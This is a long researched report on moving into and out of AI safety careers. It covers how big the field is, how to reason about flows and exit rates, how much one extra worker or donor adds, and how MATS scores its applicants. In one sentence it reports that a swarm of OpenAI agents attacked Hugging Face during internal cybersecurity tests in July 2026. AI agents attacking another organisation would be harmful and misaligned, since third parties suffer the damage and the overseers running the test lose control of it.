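# Career moves into and out of AI safety: who switches, who leaves, and what the evidence shows

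## The claim that few people leave AI safety work

AI safety work is paid or grant-funded work whose main purpose is to reduce serious harm from artificial intelligence. It includes research on AI systems, policy work, and the jobs that support both. The occupation is small and young, and people come to it from trading, software, science, law and government. Some of them say they know of nobody who left AI safety for one of those fields, and they offer this as a reason for others to make the switch.

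The clearest statement of the claim is in a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. A quantitative trader wrote it after spending a summer sabbatical at MATS, a large AI safety research fellowship, and then leaving the trading firm to work on AI risk. Writing for people in similarly competitive jobs, the trader proposed the "talent-adjusted flow" between AI safety and the alternatives as a proxy for whether the switch is wise. The trader knew of various extremely competent people who had moved into the field and nobody who had moved out. The trader admitted having no concrete numbers, but kept the argument because many readers would probably recognise the pattern. It takes up a few sentences of a long post that is mostly about how much one more person can contribute.

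An observation like this can stand for at least four claims, and they need different evidence.

The weakest version of the claim is that, in a given year, more people take up AI safety work than leave it. Checking this requires counting both the people who enter and the people who leave.

A stronger claim, about rates, is that an individual AI safety worker is less likely to leave the field than an individual finance worker is to enter it. The total number of people who move each way cannot settle this, because finance employs far more people than AI safety does.

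The words "talent-adjusted" can be read to mean that the most able people only move into AI safety, never out of it, whatever everyone else does. A single very able person leaving would refute that claim if it is meant literally. A weaker version, that the most able people mostly move into the field, is hard to test because someone must first decide who the most able people are.

Finally, the trader treats the pattern as advice. If able people keep choosing AI safety and do not go back, perhaps they have learned something about the choice that an outsider should consider. This inference could be wrong even if the claims about totals, rates and ability were all true. People stay in jobs because the pay is good or because their friends are there, and neither reason is much evidence about whether the next person would do more good by joining them.

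### The work and the people who do it

Technical researchers study AI models directly. Some work on interpretability, which means tracing the computations inside a model to learn why it behaves as it does. Others write evaluations (tests of what a model can do and whether it misbehaves) or look for ways to supervise systems whose output people cannot easily check. Security specialists protect AI systems against theft and tampering. Policy staff research and draft rules, lobby governments, and write the internal policies of AI companies. Other people support the field by running operations, organising fellowships and careers advice, or making grants. One insider estimated in spring 2026 that there were only 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide.

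Many of these people work for frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Others work for government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, or for non-profit institutes, universities, foundations and a few start-ups. Some have no employer and fund their research with grants.

Nobody keeps an official register of AI safety workers. The most recent field-wide headcount with a public method is from September 2025. Its compiler searched for AI safety organisations using web searches and Google's Gemini Deep Research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) each had working on AI safety. The estimates came to about 600 FTEs in technical work, at 68 active organisations, and about 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, at 45.

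The list's individual entries are rough and err in both directions. The list gave ten technical FTEs to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where a member estimated 18. It gave 25 to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where a member thought perhaps a quarter of the work bore on the governance of very advanced AI. Apart Research appears twice, with ten FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. Chinese institutes are largely missing, as are academics who work on safety but do not describe their groups that way. One critic of the list acknowledged that some employees of safety organisations do not work on safety, but expected the list to undercount overall, which seems right.

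The largest gap in the 2025 list is probably at the frontier laboratories. The list had 105 FTEs for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together, and no entry for xAI. A March 2026 column in the newspaper Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reported a higher count for the four companies. They had declined to give figures, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai identified 373 people in full-time safety work, among more than 11,000 employees.

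Part of that difference comes from hiring in the intervening months, and part comes from definitions. Glass.ai used a broad definition that included fellows on temporary contracts, participants in bug bounty schemes and staff who try to keep chatbots from harming users' mental health. Even so, three of the companies objected that the numbers were too low. Anthropic said that the estimate of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing risks from advanced AI, but it didn't give a number. Replacing the laboratories' entries in the 2025 list with Glass.ai's 373 brings the total for the field to almost 1,400, without accounting for growth elsewhere.

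Broader guesses are higher. In February 2026 the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours estimated in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that "only a few thousand people" were working on the most important challenges from AI. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the charity, told a reader of his newsletter that he was confident of "thousands rather than tens of thousands" for misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend. He based this on his knowledge of the organisations, and added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates that were still unpublished. The trader guessed 1,000 to 5,000 in September 2026. All these figures are compatible, but mainly because the ranges are so wide.

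The field is much smaller under a narrower definition. In June 2026 a LessWrong post titled *psa almost nobody is working on alignment* set off a debate about who should count. One participant rejected the title's claim and put "direct alignment work" at probably a few hundred people, including those who study how current models generalise or try to make them more honest. Another replied that people who adjust the instructions given to today's commercial models are not meaningfully working on the problem of far more powerful ones.

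Labour economists would start by defining the occupation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, did this for a related occupation in June 2026, defining AI development jobs as roles that need specialised knowledge and contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems. It then trained a classifier that found about 1.6 million such roles in US job postings from January 2010 to February 2026, and used a separate dataset of employee profiles to estimate how many people held these jobs. Public counts of AI safety workers are much cruder.

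The field's growth is easier to establish than its size, but the rate of growth is also uncertain. An earlier estimate by the person who compiled the 2025 list put the field at about 400 people in 2022. *How many people are working directly on reducing existential risk from AI?*, an 80,000 Hours estimate from January 2023, also gave about 400 FTEs. Going from 400 to 1,100 in three years is growth of roughly 40% a year, but an exponential curve fitted to the technical organisations' FTEs from 2010 to 2025 gives only 21% a year. The non-technical figure rose from 100 to 500 between 2022 and 2025, but the earlier estimate probably missed people who were already in the field.

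Particular employers have grown much faster. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said in January 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year, while MATS and the non-profit FAR.AI were doubling. He was giving examples of fast-hiring employers, so these rates are a poor guide to the average. The supply of newcomers is large in any case. Organisers expected AI safety research fellowships to turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice the number of FTEs on the 2025 list, though finishing a fellowship doesn't guarantee a job in the field.

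### Stocks, flows and rates

To distinguish the terms, suppose that AI safety employs 1,000 people on 1 January and trading firms employ 50,000. Over the year, 300 people enter AI safety, 50 of them from trading firms, and 100 of the original 1,000 leave. Of those who leave, 10 go to trading firms, 30 to capabilities work (work mainly meant to make AI systems more powerful or useful), and 60 to other jobs.

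The *stock* is the number of people in an occupation at a given time, which here rises from 1,000 to 1,200. A *gross flow* counts moves in one direction, such as the 300 arrivals or the 100 departures. The *net flow* is arrivals minus departures, here a gain of 200. The *exit rate* is the share of people in the occupation who leave it in a year, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%.

*Retention* is measured for a single entering group. If 255 of the 300 arrivals are still in the field a year after they joined, one-year retention is 85%. The 15% who left can differ from the exit rate for the whole field, because newcomers may leave faster or slower than people who have been there for years. A *reverse move* is a move from AI safety work to an occupation outside it, including a return to a previous occupation. All 100 leavers in the example made a reverse move.

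The claim about totals, that more people enter than leave, is true in this invented field. It is also true of moves between the field and trading firms, since 50 people came from those firms and ten went to them. Any growing occupation takes in more people than it loses, so the claim is almost certainly true of AI safety as a whole.

The claim about rates is false in the same field. During the year, one trader in a thousand entered AI safety, while one safety worker in ten left it and one in a hundred left for a trading firm. A safety worker was ten times as likely to move to trading as a trader was to move to safety, even though five times as many people moved from trading to safety. Someone with friends in both occupations would hear mostly about people moving into safety.

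A talent-adjusted flow would weight each mover by ability before subtracting departures from arrivals. There is no agreed formula for the weights, and they can change the result. In the exchange with trading firms, 50 people arrived and ten left, so AI safety has a net gain of 40 if everyone counts equally. If each leaver counts for more than five times as much as each arrival, it has a net loss. The trader who proposed the measure did not say how to weight anyone, so for now it is an impression of who is moving.

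### Who counts as having left

Even with a complete record of job changes, people could disagree about whether some moves count as leaving AI safety. But a safety researcher who joins a trading firm has left by any reasonable definition, because both the employer and the purpose of the work have changed.

Whether someone has left AI safety is unclear only if they had barely joined it. The trader spent most of the summer at MATS expecting to return to trading. If that had happened, one observer might have counted it as a departure from AI safety, while another might have said the trader tried a fellowship during a sabbatical and never joined the field. How such cases are counted matters because fellowships exist partly to let people try the work and decide against it.

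A safety researcher who joins a capabilities team is much harder to classify. Under the definitions here this is a reverse move, because the purpose of the work has changed. But the researcher may keep the same employer, in which case a record that lists only employers would show no change. Even the job title may stay the same, since many laboratory staff are called "member of technical staff", a title that Glass.ai had to look beyond in its count.

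The researcher may also deny having left. Kidd described a strategy of building AI systems that speed up safety research more than capabilities research, and he thought the field was devoting much of its money and staff to it. Someone who trains such a system makes an AI model more capable but can sincerely regard the job as safety work. Part of Kidd's interview on The Cognitive Revolution was about whether safety and capabilities work can be cleanly separated, a question on which well-informed people disagree. A definition based on main purpose is usable, but someone still has to judge the purpose, and the person in the job has an interest in the answer.

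The opposite mistake is to count researchers who change safety employers as having left the field. If someone moved from the UK's AI Security Institute to an alignment team at Anthropic, comparing the institute's staff pages from one year to the next would show a departure, even though that person still worked on AI safety. Closures produce many such cases at once. When the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford closed in 2024, everyone still there left a safety employer, and only their next jobs could show how many had left safety work.

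These choices can change the result. Suppose that in the invented field another 60 people moved from one safety employer to another during the year. Counting only people who leave both safety and capabilities work gives an exit rate of 7%. Adding the 30 who joined capabilities teams makes it 10%, and counting every change of employer as an exit makes it 16%. It is unclear from the trader's remark about knowing nobody who had moved "in the opposite direction" whether a former safety researcher on a capabilities team would have counted.

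## How a person in a well-paid career weighs the switch

In the post, the trader answers an objection heard from various people. They granted that AI might have a 10 to 30% chance of causing a catastrophe within a few years. But they argued that thousands of people already worked on the problem, so an inexperienced newcomer could contribute only a tiny share of whatever the field achieved, and a comfortable, well-paid job seemed too much to give up for that.

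For most of the sabbatical at MATS, the trader had been close to this view and planned to go back. Theoretical arguments about AI risk seemed to depend on people making bad decisions, and the trader expected the world to respond sensibly to real danger. Then, in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, during internal cybersecurity tests, according to Platformer.

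The incident changed the trader's view of the danger, but it was at MATS that the trader came to think one more person could do much about it, after seeing important problems with too few people and organisations working on them. The trader was also strongly influenced by a colleague's warning that it might be too late to act by the time the risks were clear enough to convince a sceptic.

Someone in a well-paid career who is considering a safety job has to weigh its counterfactual impact against the pay and donations they would give up and the risk that they could not return to their old career. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if they take the job and what would have happened otherwise, and it depends partly on how well they fit the work.

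### Why headcount is a poor guide

The objection assumes that a newcomer's impact is roughly the field's total impact divided by the number of people in it. The trader replied that "no conservation law" makes individual contributions add up to the total.

Suppose a safety test requires five engineers, exactly five are working on it, and finishing it prevents 100 units of harm. If any one of them left, the test could not be finished, so each has a counterfactual impact of 100. Their impacts add up to 500, although together they prevent only 100. Dividing the 100 equally would credit each engineer with 20.

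Now suppose any one of the five could do the test alone. If one left, the others would still finish it, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. The individual impacts add up to zero, even though the group prevents 100 units of harm.

The headcount method can also overstate what a newcomer adds, because people often do the most valuable work first, though the trader took the method's failure as good news for newcomers. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, assumed that the risk falls by 5% each time the cumulative research effort doubles. In a simplified version where every doubling brings the same benefit and effort has already doubled ten times, the next person adds only about a seventh of the average contribution. Hazem, a first-year university student choosing a career, admitted that nobody had measured the effect of a doubling.

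For someone applying to an existing organisation, how much they would add depends largely on who would get the job instead. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*, a post with a mathematical model of mid-career moves, compares two kinds of applicant pool. In the first, applicants are fairly similar. When more people apply, the person hired is better on average, but so is the runner-up. Under the model's assumptions these effects cancel, so however many people apply, the successful applicant adds only as much as an average applicant would add by filling a post that would otherwise stay empty.

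In the second kind of pool, a few applicants are vastly better than the rest. The gap between the person hired and the person displaced widens as more people apply, and being hired from a large pool is evidence of being one of the exceptional few. Nobody has measured which kind of pool AI safety's is closer to. The trader believed that impact is concentrated in a small number of people and that those who do well at top trading firms are probably among them. That argument depends on ability in AI safety, and success in a competitive job is weaker evidence of that than of general ability.

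### Whether founders and managers are scarce

The trader based their advice to newcomers on the view that the field has plenty of money and technically able applicants, but few people who can start organisations or manage their staff. Someone used to running things under pressure could therefore do more by creating jobs for others than by competing for an existing one.

*AI safety undervalues founders*, a 2025 post by someone who helped to build MATS, reports that applications from would-be fellows were growing 1.8-fold a year and applications from would-be mentors 2.2-fold, while the number of researchers who went on to work in the field was growing only 1.25-fold. The field may have too few organisations to employ the applicants, but the same figures would appear if most of the extra applicants were unsuitable.

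*A map of work needed to achieve safe AI* reports that many people are also trying to enter policy work, with 1,300 applying for the 2026 winter fellowship at the research centre GovAI. It lists shortages of mentors, organisations, and people with leadership, management, policy and communication skills. Mentors may not be scarce everywhere. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026, and the trader also said that a lack of mentors did not limit MATS's growth.

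Funders also describe a shortage of people. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, gave over $400 million in 2025 and planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Its grantmakers routinely say that staff time limits how much they give. Luke Muehlhauser, one of its managing directors, said a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and without the hire that money would usually go unspent for another year. Coefficient is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours, so this evidence is not independent, though a funder has little reason to invent a shortage of people to spend its money.

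The trader's own figures support the argument less well. The trader tentatively estimated that people make about 400 attempts a year to start safety organisations, of which 20 to 40 are somewhat successful. That is a failure rate of at least 90% and, using the trader's guess at the field's size, one attempt for every three to 13 people in the field. If those guesses are roughly right, plenty of people are willing to try, but too few succeed.

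A critic who replied to *AI safety undervalues founders* wanted more organisations but thought the case for founders themselves was weak. The critic thought the best organisations came from people who had come to understand the problem well, often by writing about it. A safety organisation with a mistaken plan can keep growing, whereas a business that makes something useless loses its customers. The critic expected that young people urged to found something would mostly end up selling training environments to AI companies, which could make matters worse. The post's author replied that two such start-ups had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promote it. Neither had a measure of how much good the 150 had done.

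The field plausibly lacks capable managers. Several people who hire or fund others report a shortage, though many of them run or fund the programmes that would expand. It is much less clear that a trader can fill the gap, because a few years of trading can show quick judgement and independence without involving any management. An engineer who has run a large team, or a scientist who has run a laboratory, has more direct evidence of management skill.

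### When a trial is worth its cost

The trader recommended testing the switch in stages: about 30 hours of reading to understand the risks, perhaps 60 hours on something like a small project, and then six to twelve months working in the field. A person can do the first two stages in the evenings and stop after either. The third usually means taking leave or resigning.

A simple rule shows when that third stage is worthwhile. Let *q* be the chance that the person turns out to be a good fit, and *V* the gain from moving compared with staying in the old job. *C* is the cost of the trial. If the person is not a good fit, *r* is the chance of regaining an equivalent job and *L* is the loss if they cannot. The trial pays if:

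*qV* > *C* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)*L*

The left side is the expected gain. On the right, everyone who tries incurs *C*, but only people who are a poor fit and cannot return to an equivalent job suffer *L*.

Whether a trial is worthwhile can depend heavily on the chance of regaining an equivalent job. As an illustration, suppose *q* is 0.2 and, in arbitrary units, *V* is 100, *C* is 5 and *L* is 50. With an 80% chance of regaining an equivalent job, the expected gain is 20 and the expected cost is 13, so the trial is worthwhile. With a 60% chance, the expected cost rises to 21 and the trial is no longer worthwhile. The break-even chance is 62.5%.

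The early stages, which take sixty hours of work, are useful because they change *q* before the person risks anything large. In the case above, the long trial was a slightly bad bet with *r* at 0.6. Suppose that 80% of people who would be a good fit do well on a small project, and 30% of the others do too. Someone who does well should raise *q* from 20% to 40%, which gives the long trial an expected gain of 40 against a cost of 17. Someone who does badly should lower *q* to about 7% and keep the old job.

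The first two stages of exploration take few hours, but the third can be expensive for a person in finance, even though the trader called exploration cheap. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give in quantitative trading* puts starting pay at roughly $100,000 to $300,000 a year. Six to twelve months away would cost a new trader between $50,000 and $300,000 before tax, less any stipend, and would cost a senior trader far more.

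The trader also thought that most readers could return to their old job or a similar one within six to twelve months. This implies a high value of *r*, but the trader knew of no one who had moved back, so the assumption was not based on observed cases. It was also safer for someone on sabbatical than for someone who had resigned.

*Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* makes the same assumption, and its author calls it optimistic. The post follows Alice, a fictional software engineer in her mid-thirties with enough savings for six months without pay. Suitable jobs appear at random, and she has the same chance of getting each one. She should multiply the number of openings a year by her chance of getting each one and by how much more the new job is worth in the long term than the old one, and keep searching only if the result exceeds the annual cost of the search. Larger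 savings give her more attempts but don't change whether each attempt is worth making.

If Alice finds nothing in six months, she has spent $25,000 that she could have donated. The model may also overestimate her chances, because it treats each application as independent, when in practice each rejection is some evidence that the next employer will turn her down too. The post therefore recommends applying for a few jobs before leaving the current one. It also suggests applying for a career-transition grant and treating a refusal as a reason not to quit.

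These calculations all leave out risk aversion. A person with savings and no dependants might reasonably accept a one-in-five chance of success for a large enough gain, while a parent with a mortgage might just as reasonably refuse the same odds.

### Staying in finance and donating

A trader who stays in the job can still fund other people's work on AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* describes this option as taking a better-paid job than one otherwise would and donating much of the extra income. The case for doing so is strongest for people better suited to the well-paid job than to direct work.

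Quantitative trading is one of the best jobs for earning to give. 80,000 Hours estimates that someone able to work at a good firm can expect to earn about $1 million a year on average over a career, and that partners can earn more than $10 million. It also said, in an introduction to a podcast episode on the subject, that it knew several people who could donate over $1 million a year this way.

80,000 Hours has become less positive about quantitative trading as a way to earn money to donate. An older profile, *Trading in quantitative hedge funds (for earning to give)*, rated the path "Recommended". The current profile rates it "Sometimes recommended" and says that most people's best options involve working directly on a problem. According to 80,000 Hours, someone well suited to one of its priority careers would need to earn far more elsewhere to do more good by donating, though trading can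 sometimes pay enough.

In the trial rule, *V* is the gain compared with staying, so the good a person would do by staying and donating is subtracted from it. In the illustration with an 80% chance of return, *V* was 100 for someone who would do no good by staying. For someone whose donations would be worth 35 on the same scale, *V* falls to 65 and the trial only breaks even. Under this rule, anyone whose donations would be worth more than 35 would do more good by staying in finance.

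How much good the money does depends on what the field is short of. A trader who gives away half of a $1 million income adds $500,000 a year, or 0.05% of what Coefficient planned to spend in 2026. If large funders already struggle to spend what they have, that addition may do little for a while. According to 80,000 Hours, Muehlhauser says many missing projects could attract substantial backing if people were willing to build them. But a donor who finds small projects before the large funders do also supplies some of the judgement the field lacks. Finding such projects takes time and knowledge of the field, and a trading job provides neither.

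Direct work therefore has the advantage when a person would do work that nobody else would do, especially if the money for it already exists. Donating has the advantage when the person would be one of many similar applicants, earns an exceptional amount, and will reliably give it away. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* concludes that donating is better under most versions of its model, except where a few applicants are far better than the rest and the person is one of them. The model covers only applications to existing organisations, so it doesn't address the trader's argument for founding new ones. It also leaves out the possibility that money is hard to spend well.

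Hazem reached the opposite conclusion, that a new graduate would have to donate about $5.1 million a year to match a career in safety research, which few traders could do. But Hazem compared the career with donations to GiveWell's recommended global health charities, so the estimate is of little use for judging the choice of a trader who would fund AI safety. Hazem also assumed a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe, wrongly attributing it to a group of forecasters whose real figure was 25%. After a member of the group pointed out the error, Hazem endorsed the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Under more sceptical settings, the required donation had fallen to $1 million a year.

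Two replies to Hazem challenged a more basic assumption than the inputs, that safety work does good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for decades, argued that the hard part is making sure one's impact is positive at all, because poor work distracts people and exaggerated results give them false hope. Michael Dickens thought that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. If they are right about a particular job, *V* is negative and no trial of it can be worthwhile. A donor who funds the same work would also be doing harm.

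### Three people who switched

Cameron Holmes spent more than a decade building software in finance and came to lead a team of product managers. He explored AI safety for about 18 months while keeping his job. He took an evening course, sought careers advice, and once applied for ten things without getting an interview. In January 2025 he became a research manager at MATS in London.

Holmes took a substantial pay cut. He had two young daughters, and the family decided in advance on the minimum it needed. He also ruled out short-term and grant-funded work, which excluded many of the trials open to the trader. He kept his job while he searched, so he would still have it if the search failed, but searching took up a year and a half of his spare time. His experience matched the field's reported shortage unusually well, since he had managed people and had recently helped to run an internship programme.

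Alex Irpan made a much smaller switch. After eight years in robotics research, he moved to the AI safety team at Google DeepMind without leaving the company. A colleague had argued that research rewards specialisation and that leaving robotics would give up an advantage. Irpan thought that some of his experience would transfer, and that he had enough of a safety net if the move failed.

Irpan had once worked through a series of questions about AI risk and estimated roughly a 2% chance of disaster, far below the 10 to 30% that the trader's acquaintances had accepted while staying in their jobs. He thought 2% was enough to justify attention. He was also interested in the problem of getting AI agents to choose good actions and wanted a change, and he said he wasn't calculating his expected impact. He added that the move might not be permanent and that he would reconsider if progress in AI stalled.

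Adam Shai gave up the most specialised career of the three. He had spent more than a decade working to become a neuroscience professor before he left for full-time technical safety research. He worried about whether he could succeed in a new field and support his family, and he found it hard to stop thinking of himself as a neuroscientist. A year later he wished he had moved sooner.

Of the three men, Shai probably had the worst chance of resuming his old path, since a gap in research makes an academic post harder to get. A high *L* and a low *r* would have counted heavily against a trial, yet he was glad he had switched. His being glad is weak evidence about the odds he faced, because all three men found a place in the field, and people who spend 18 months applying and then give up are less likely to publish an account of it.

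These accounts also come from early in each person's new career. Holmes had been at MATS for several months and Shai had been in safety research for a year, while Irpan had only just moved. Another former neuroscientist, who had made the same switch in 2015, replied to Shai that it had been hard for them too. They still hoped to go back to neuroscience one day if the arrival of very advanced AI went well.

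## How programmes and employers judge career changers

Holmes, Irpan and Shai all found a team that would take them, but most people who apply to AI safety programmes do not. MATS accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022. For summer 2026 it had 2,203 applicants and made 126 offers, an acceptance rate of 5.7%.

The 2026 figures come from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned set of 31 analyses dated 10 May that MATS does not appear to have acknowledged publicly. It evidently draws on internal records, because it covers application scores and mentors' ratings of fellows from several cohorts. Its figures for the size of the programme, about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, also match MATS's *Summer 2026* page. The 2026 figures are probably genuine, but outsiders cannot check them.

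### From application to offer

Applicants for summer 2026 described their background, experience and motivation. A language model screened out about the weakest 10%, then scored the rest against written criteria. According to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, one of the 31 analyses, 804 people, selected mostly on those scores, went on to apply to particular mentors. The mentors interviewed and tested the applicants who interested them, and ranked 189 as people they would like to work with. Two-thirds of the 189 received offers.

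Mentors choose their own tests for applicants. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, asks applicants to spend about ten hours investigating a problem and present what they found. A group of mentors led by Anthropic and OpenAI uses a five-hour take-home engineering test. Kidd preferred tests that resemble the research itself. He also told applicants they needed a finished piece of work with their name on it and references from people the field trusts.

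References are a particular problem for outsiders. Each applicant could name two referees, and the unsigned analysis sorted these into eight types, including AI safety organisations, universities, government and other industries. Of these types, referees at AI safety organisations were most strongly associated with an applicant being ranked by a mentor. A trader's former manager may know the trader's work far better than a safety researcher who met the trader on a short course, but mentors are less likely to know the manager. The analysis recommended pointing out referees from AI safety organisations to mentors, which would probably increase outsiders' disadvantage.

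MATS does not formally require experience in AI safety. It says it takes engineers, technical leads and senior policymakers, among others, but that the strongest candidates have a relevant track record and clear commitment to its mission. Kidd said the median fellow was 27, about 15% had PhDs, and the oldest in a recent cohort was between 55 and 60. About 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before.

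Fellowships also serve as long trial periods. MATS mentors supervise fellows for 10 to 12 weeks, and Kidd said that about 75% of fellows continue for at least another six months. By then a mentor has seen far more of a person's work than an interview would show, and can write the kind of reference that outsiders lack. In a 2025 survey, 32 MATS alumni credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Alumni therefore valued the credentials almost as often as the training, though the survey was voluntary and probably attracted the more successful ones.

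### How the scoring formula treated outside experience

Most applicants chose MATS's empirical track, for research based on experiments. *Are the composite weights right?* gives the formula for their scores:

Score = 0.50*mR* + 0.35*T* + 0.15*S*

*R* is research skill, *T* is technical execution and *S* is soft skills. Technical execution is a weighted average of machine learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). The multiplier *m* reduces the research mark when an applicant's experience is less relevant to the mentors' projects. It is 1.0 for direct experience, 0.85 for adjacent and 0.60 for distant.

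The real marks ran from 0 to 4, but this example uses marks out of 100 to make the arithmetic easier. Suppose an applicant has 80 for research skill, 90 for technical execution and 80 for soft skills. With direct experience, these contribute 40, 31.5 and 12 points, for a total of 83.5. With adjacent experience, the research contribution falls to 34 and the total to 77.5. With distant experience, it falls to 24 and the total to 67.5.

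An applicant with distant experience cannot make up that difference by being better at everything else. Perfect marks in all three categories would give them 80, below the 83.5 of the applicant with direct experience and good but imperfect marks.

Losing 16 points could easily decide whether a mentor saw the application. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* divides empirical-track applicants into fifths by score. Almost everyone in the top fifth reached the mentors, compared with 58% of the next fifth and 31% of the middle fifth.

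Experience from outside AI safety can count as directly relevant, depending on which projects the applicant chooses. In summer 2026, one group of mentors wanted to build realistic tests of AI systems' defensive cybersecurity skills, and a security engineer who applied to them might well have counted as having direct experience. A quantitative trader would find fewer projects that fit their background.

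The formula was different for policy applicants, such as people moving from law or government. It replaced technical execution with analytical communication, and it multiplied research skill by two factors, relevance to policy and technical relevance. Both factors could therefore lower the score of a lawyer with an excellent research record.

The formula's designers chose its weights by judgment. The analysis later checked them against mentors' decisions and called the relevance multipliers "essentially optimal", because no alternative it tried predicted the rankings noticeably better. But for distant experience it tried only multipliers from 0.4 to 0.7, so it never tested a small discount or none at all. It also covered only people who had reached the mentors, most of them because their discounted scores were high enough, so it is weak evidence about the applicants whom the discount kept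 out.

The same check suggested that mentors gave more weight to mathematics than the formula did. Mathematics made up 7% of the total score, but a model fitted to the mentors' rankings gave it a weight of 23% and machine learning engineering a weight of zero. A preference for mathematics could favour people from trading or physics, although the fitted weights predicted the mentors' rankings only slightly better than the original weights did.

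### How well the filters predict good work

Among applicants who reached the mentors, the score moderately predicted whom mentors would choose. In a pair of applicants, one ranked by a mentor and one not ranked by any, the ranked applicant had the higher score about 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Part of the error comes from mentors wanting different things. Those working on interpretability favoured mathematics and research skill, while those working on AI control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy AI system can do) favoured software engineering and soft skills. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, a 2024 applicant describes interviews with twelve mentors, five of whom said yes.

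A mentor's choice is also only a guess about how someone will perform. MATS asks mentors to rate fellows during the programme, and *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares these ratings with the fellows' applications. In three earlier cohorts, the application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. Each figure comes from only 55 to 67 fellows, and models fitted to so few people tend to look more accurate than they are. The ratings are also imperfect, since mentors who rated a fellow highly on one quality tended to rate that fellow highly on all the others.

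Scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, are the clearest example of a filter that predicts admission but not performance. In the same three cohorts, applicants with higher scores were considerably more likely to get in. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that, among those admitted, the correlations between coding score and mentor rating were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, and recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight.

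That recommendation goes further than the evidence. Fellows with poor coding scores presumably got in because they were strong in other ways, which would hide much of the benefit of being able to code. The test also identified some people whom the formula missed. In summer 2026 MATS let 14 applicants through to the mentors because of their coding results, and the mentors ranked five of them. They ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had got through on the formula. MATS still uses a coding assessment, and told applicants for its winter 2027 programme to expect one lasting three to five hours.

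The analysis does not show whether fellows with experience in distant fields performed worse than the others once they were in the programme, which would be the most useful comparison for career changers. Kidd said that people with research experience did much better at MATS on average. That supports valuing research skill, as the formula already does, but it doesn't show how much to discount research from another field.

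### Why employers with money still struggle to hire

Kidd said hiring managers often tell MATS that they have the money and clearly need staff but cannot find good enough people. He said this was because each new hire also takes up a manager's time. He had heard of managers at OpenAI with 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and of one on Anthropic's alignment science team with 18. A manager with that many reports has little time to train anyone, so employers look for people who can soon lead research or manage others. Kidd thought this was why many people still cannot get hired after a moderate amount of retraining.

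In 2024 a MATS team that included Kidd interviewed 31 senior people in the field about the staff they needed. The team divided researchers into three types, which differ in how easily an outsider can fill the role (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024).

"Connectors" devise new research directions by linking theory to experiments. Employers had little demand for them, and hiring one from outside the field was nearly impossible, because people learn the role mainly by thinking about AI safety for a long time. "Iterators" run experiments quickly and learn from the results. Employers, including frontier laboratories, wanted them most, and universities and companies train plenty of people with similar skills. Even so, someone from outside the field could need six months or more to learn the subject.

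"Amplifiers" have enough technical knowledge to follow the research, but mainly manage people and projects. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted them most. They were the easiest to find elsewhere, and organisations often succeeded in hiring them with little background in AI safety. This suggests that an experienced engineering manager has a better chance of moving directly into a job than a scientist who arrives with a new theory. In January 2026 Kidd said that employers still hired iterators most, but he expected demand for amplifiers to exceed demand for iterators within a year or two as AI systems did more of the coding.

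According to a review of hiring evidence from April 2026, organisations filling jobs outside research can usually recruit finance and legal staff from outside the field, but tend to want programme managers who already know it. Senior operations posts are among the hardest to fill, because candidates tend to have either experience or commitment to the mission, but not both. Security specialists are in demand at frontier laboratories, where nearly half of the posts advertised on 80,000 Hours' job board required security skills.

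There is much less evidence on policy jobs. Employers seemed to want experienced political operators and people who combine policy knowledge with technical understanding, but the most comprehensive public account of hiring needs dated from 2023. Some government jobs also require citizenship, security clearance or a particular degree, so a strong candidate may be ineligible.

### Experienced professionals who tried to switch

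An interview study published in 2026 describes the same hiring market from the applicants' side. The researchers did 25 new interviews, 18 with experienced professionals seriously trying to enter AI safety and seven with organisation leaders and people who recruit or develop staff for the field. The professionals averaged 15 years' experience, in fields including technology, law, government and healthcare. Thirteen people called the move the most complicated career change they had ever attempted.

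Many had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses and networking. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. One went through an eight-stage process over eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with the organisation's leaders and a work trial. Another completed weeks of applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer did not know what they had submitted.

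Several career changers thought that employers did not know how to assess their experience. A product specialist with about 15 years in industry said organisations could not find a way to use their skills. Another was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what kind of project would count. A reader of the study, who had worked in public health for more than 20 years, had heard from several people that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety. The reader objected that public health staff constantly have to make decisions with too little information.

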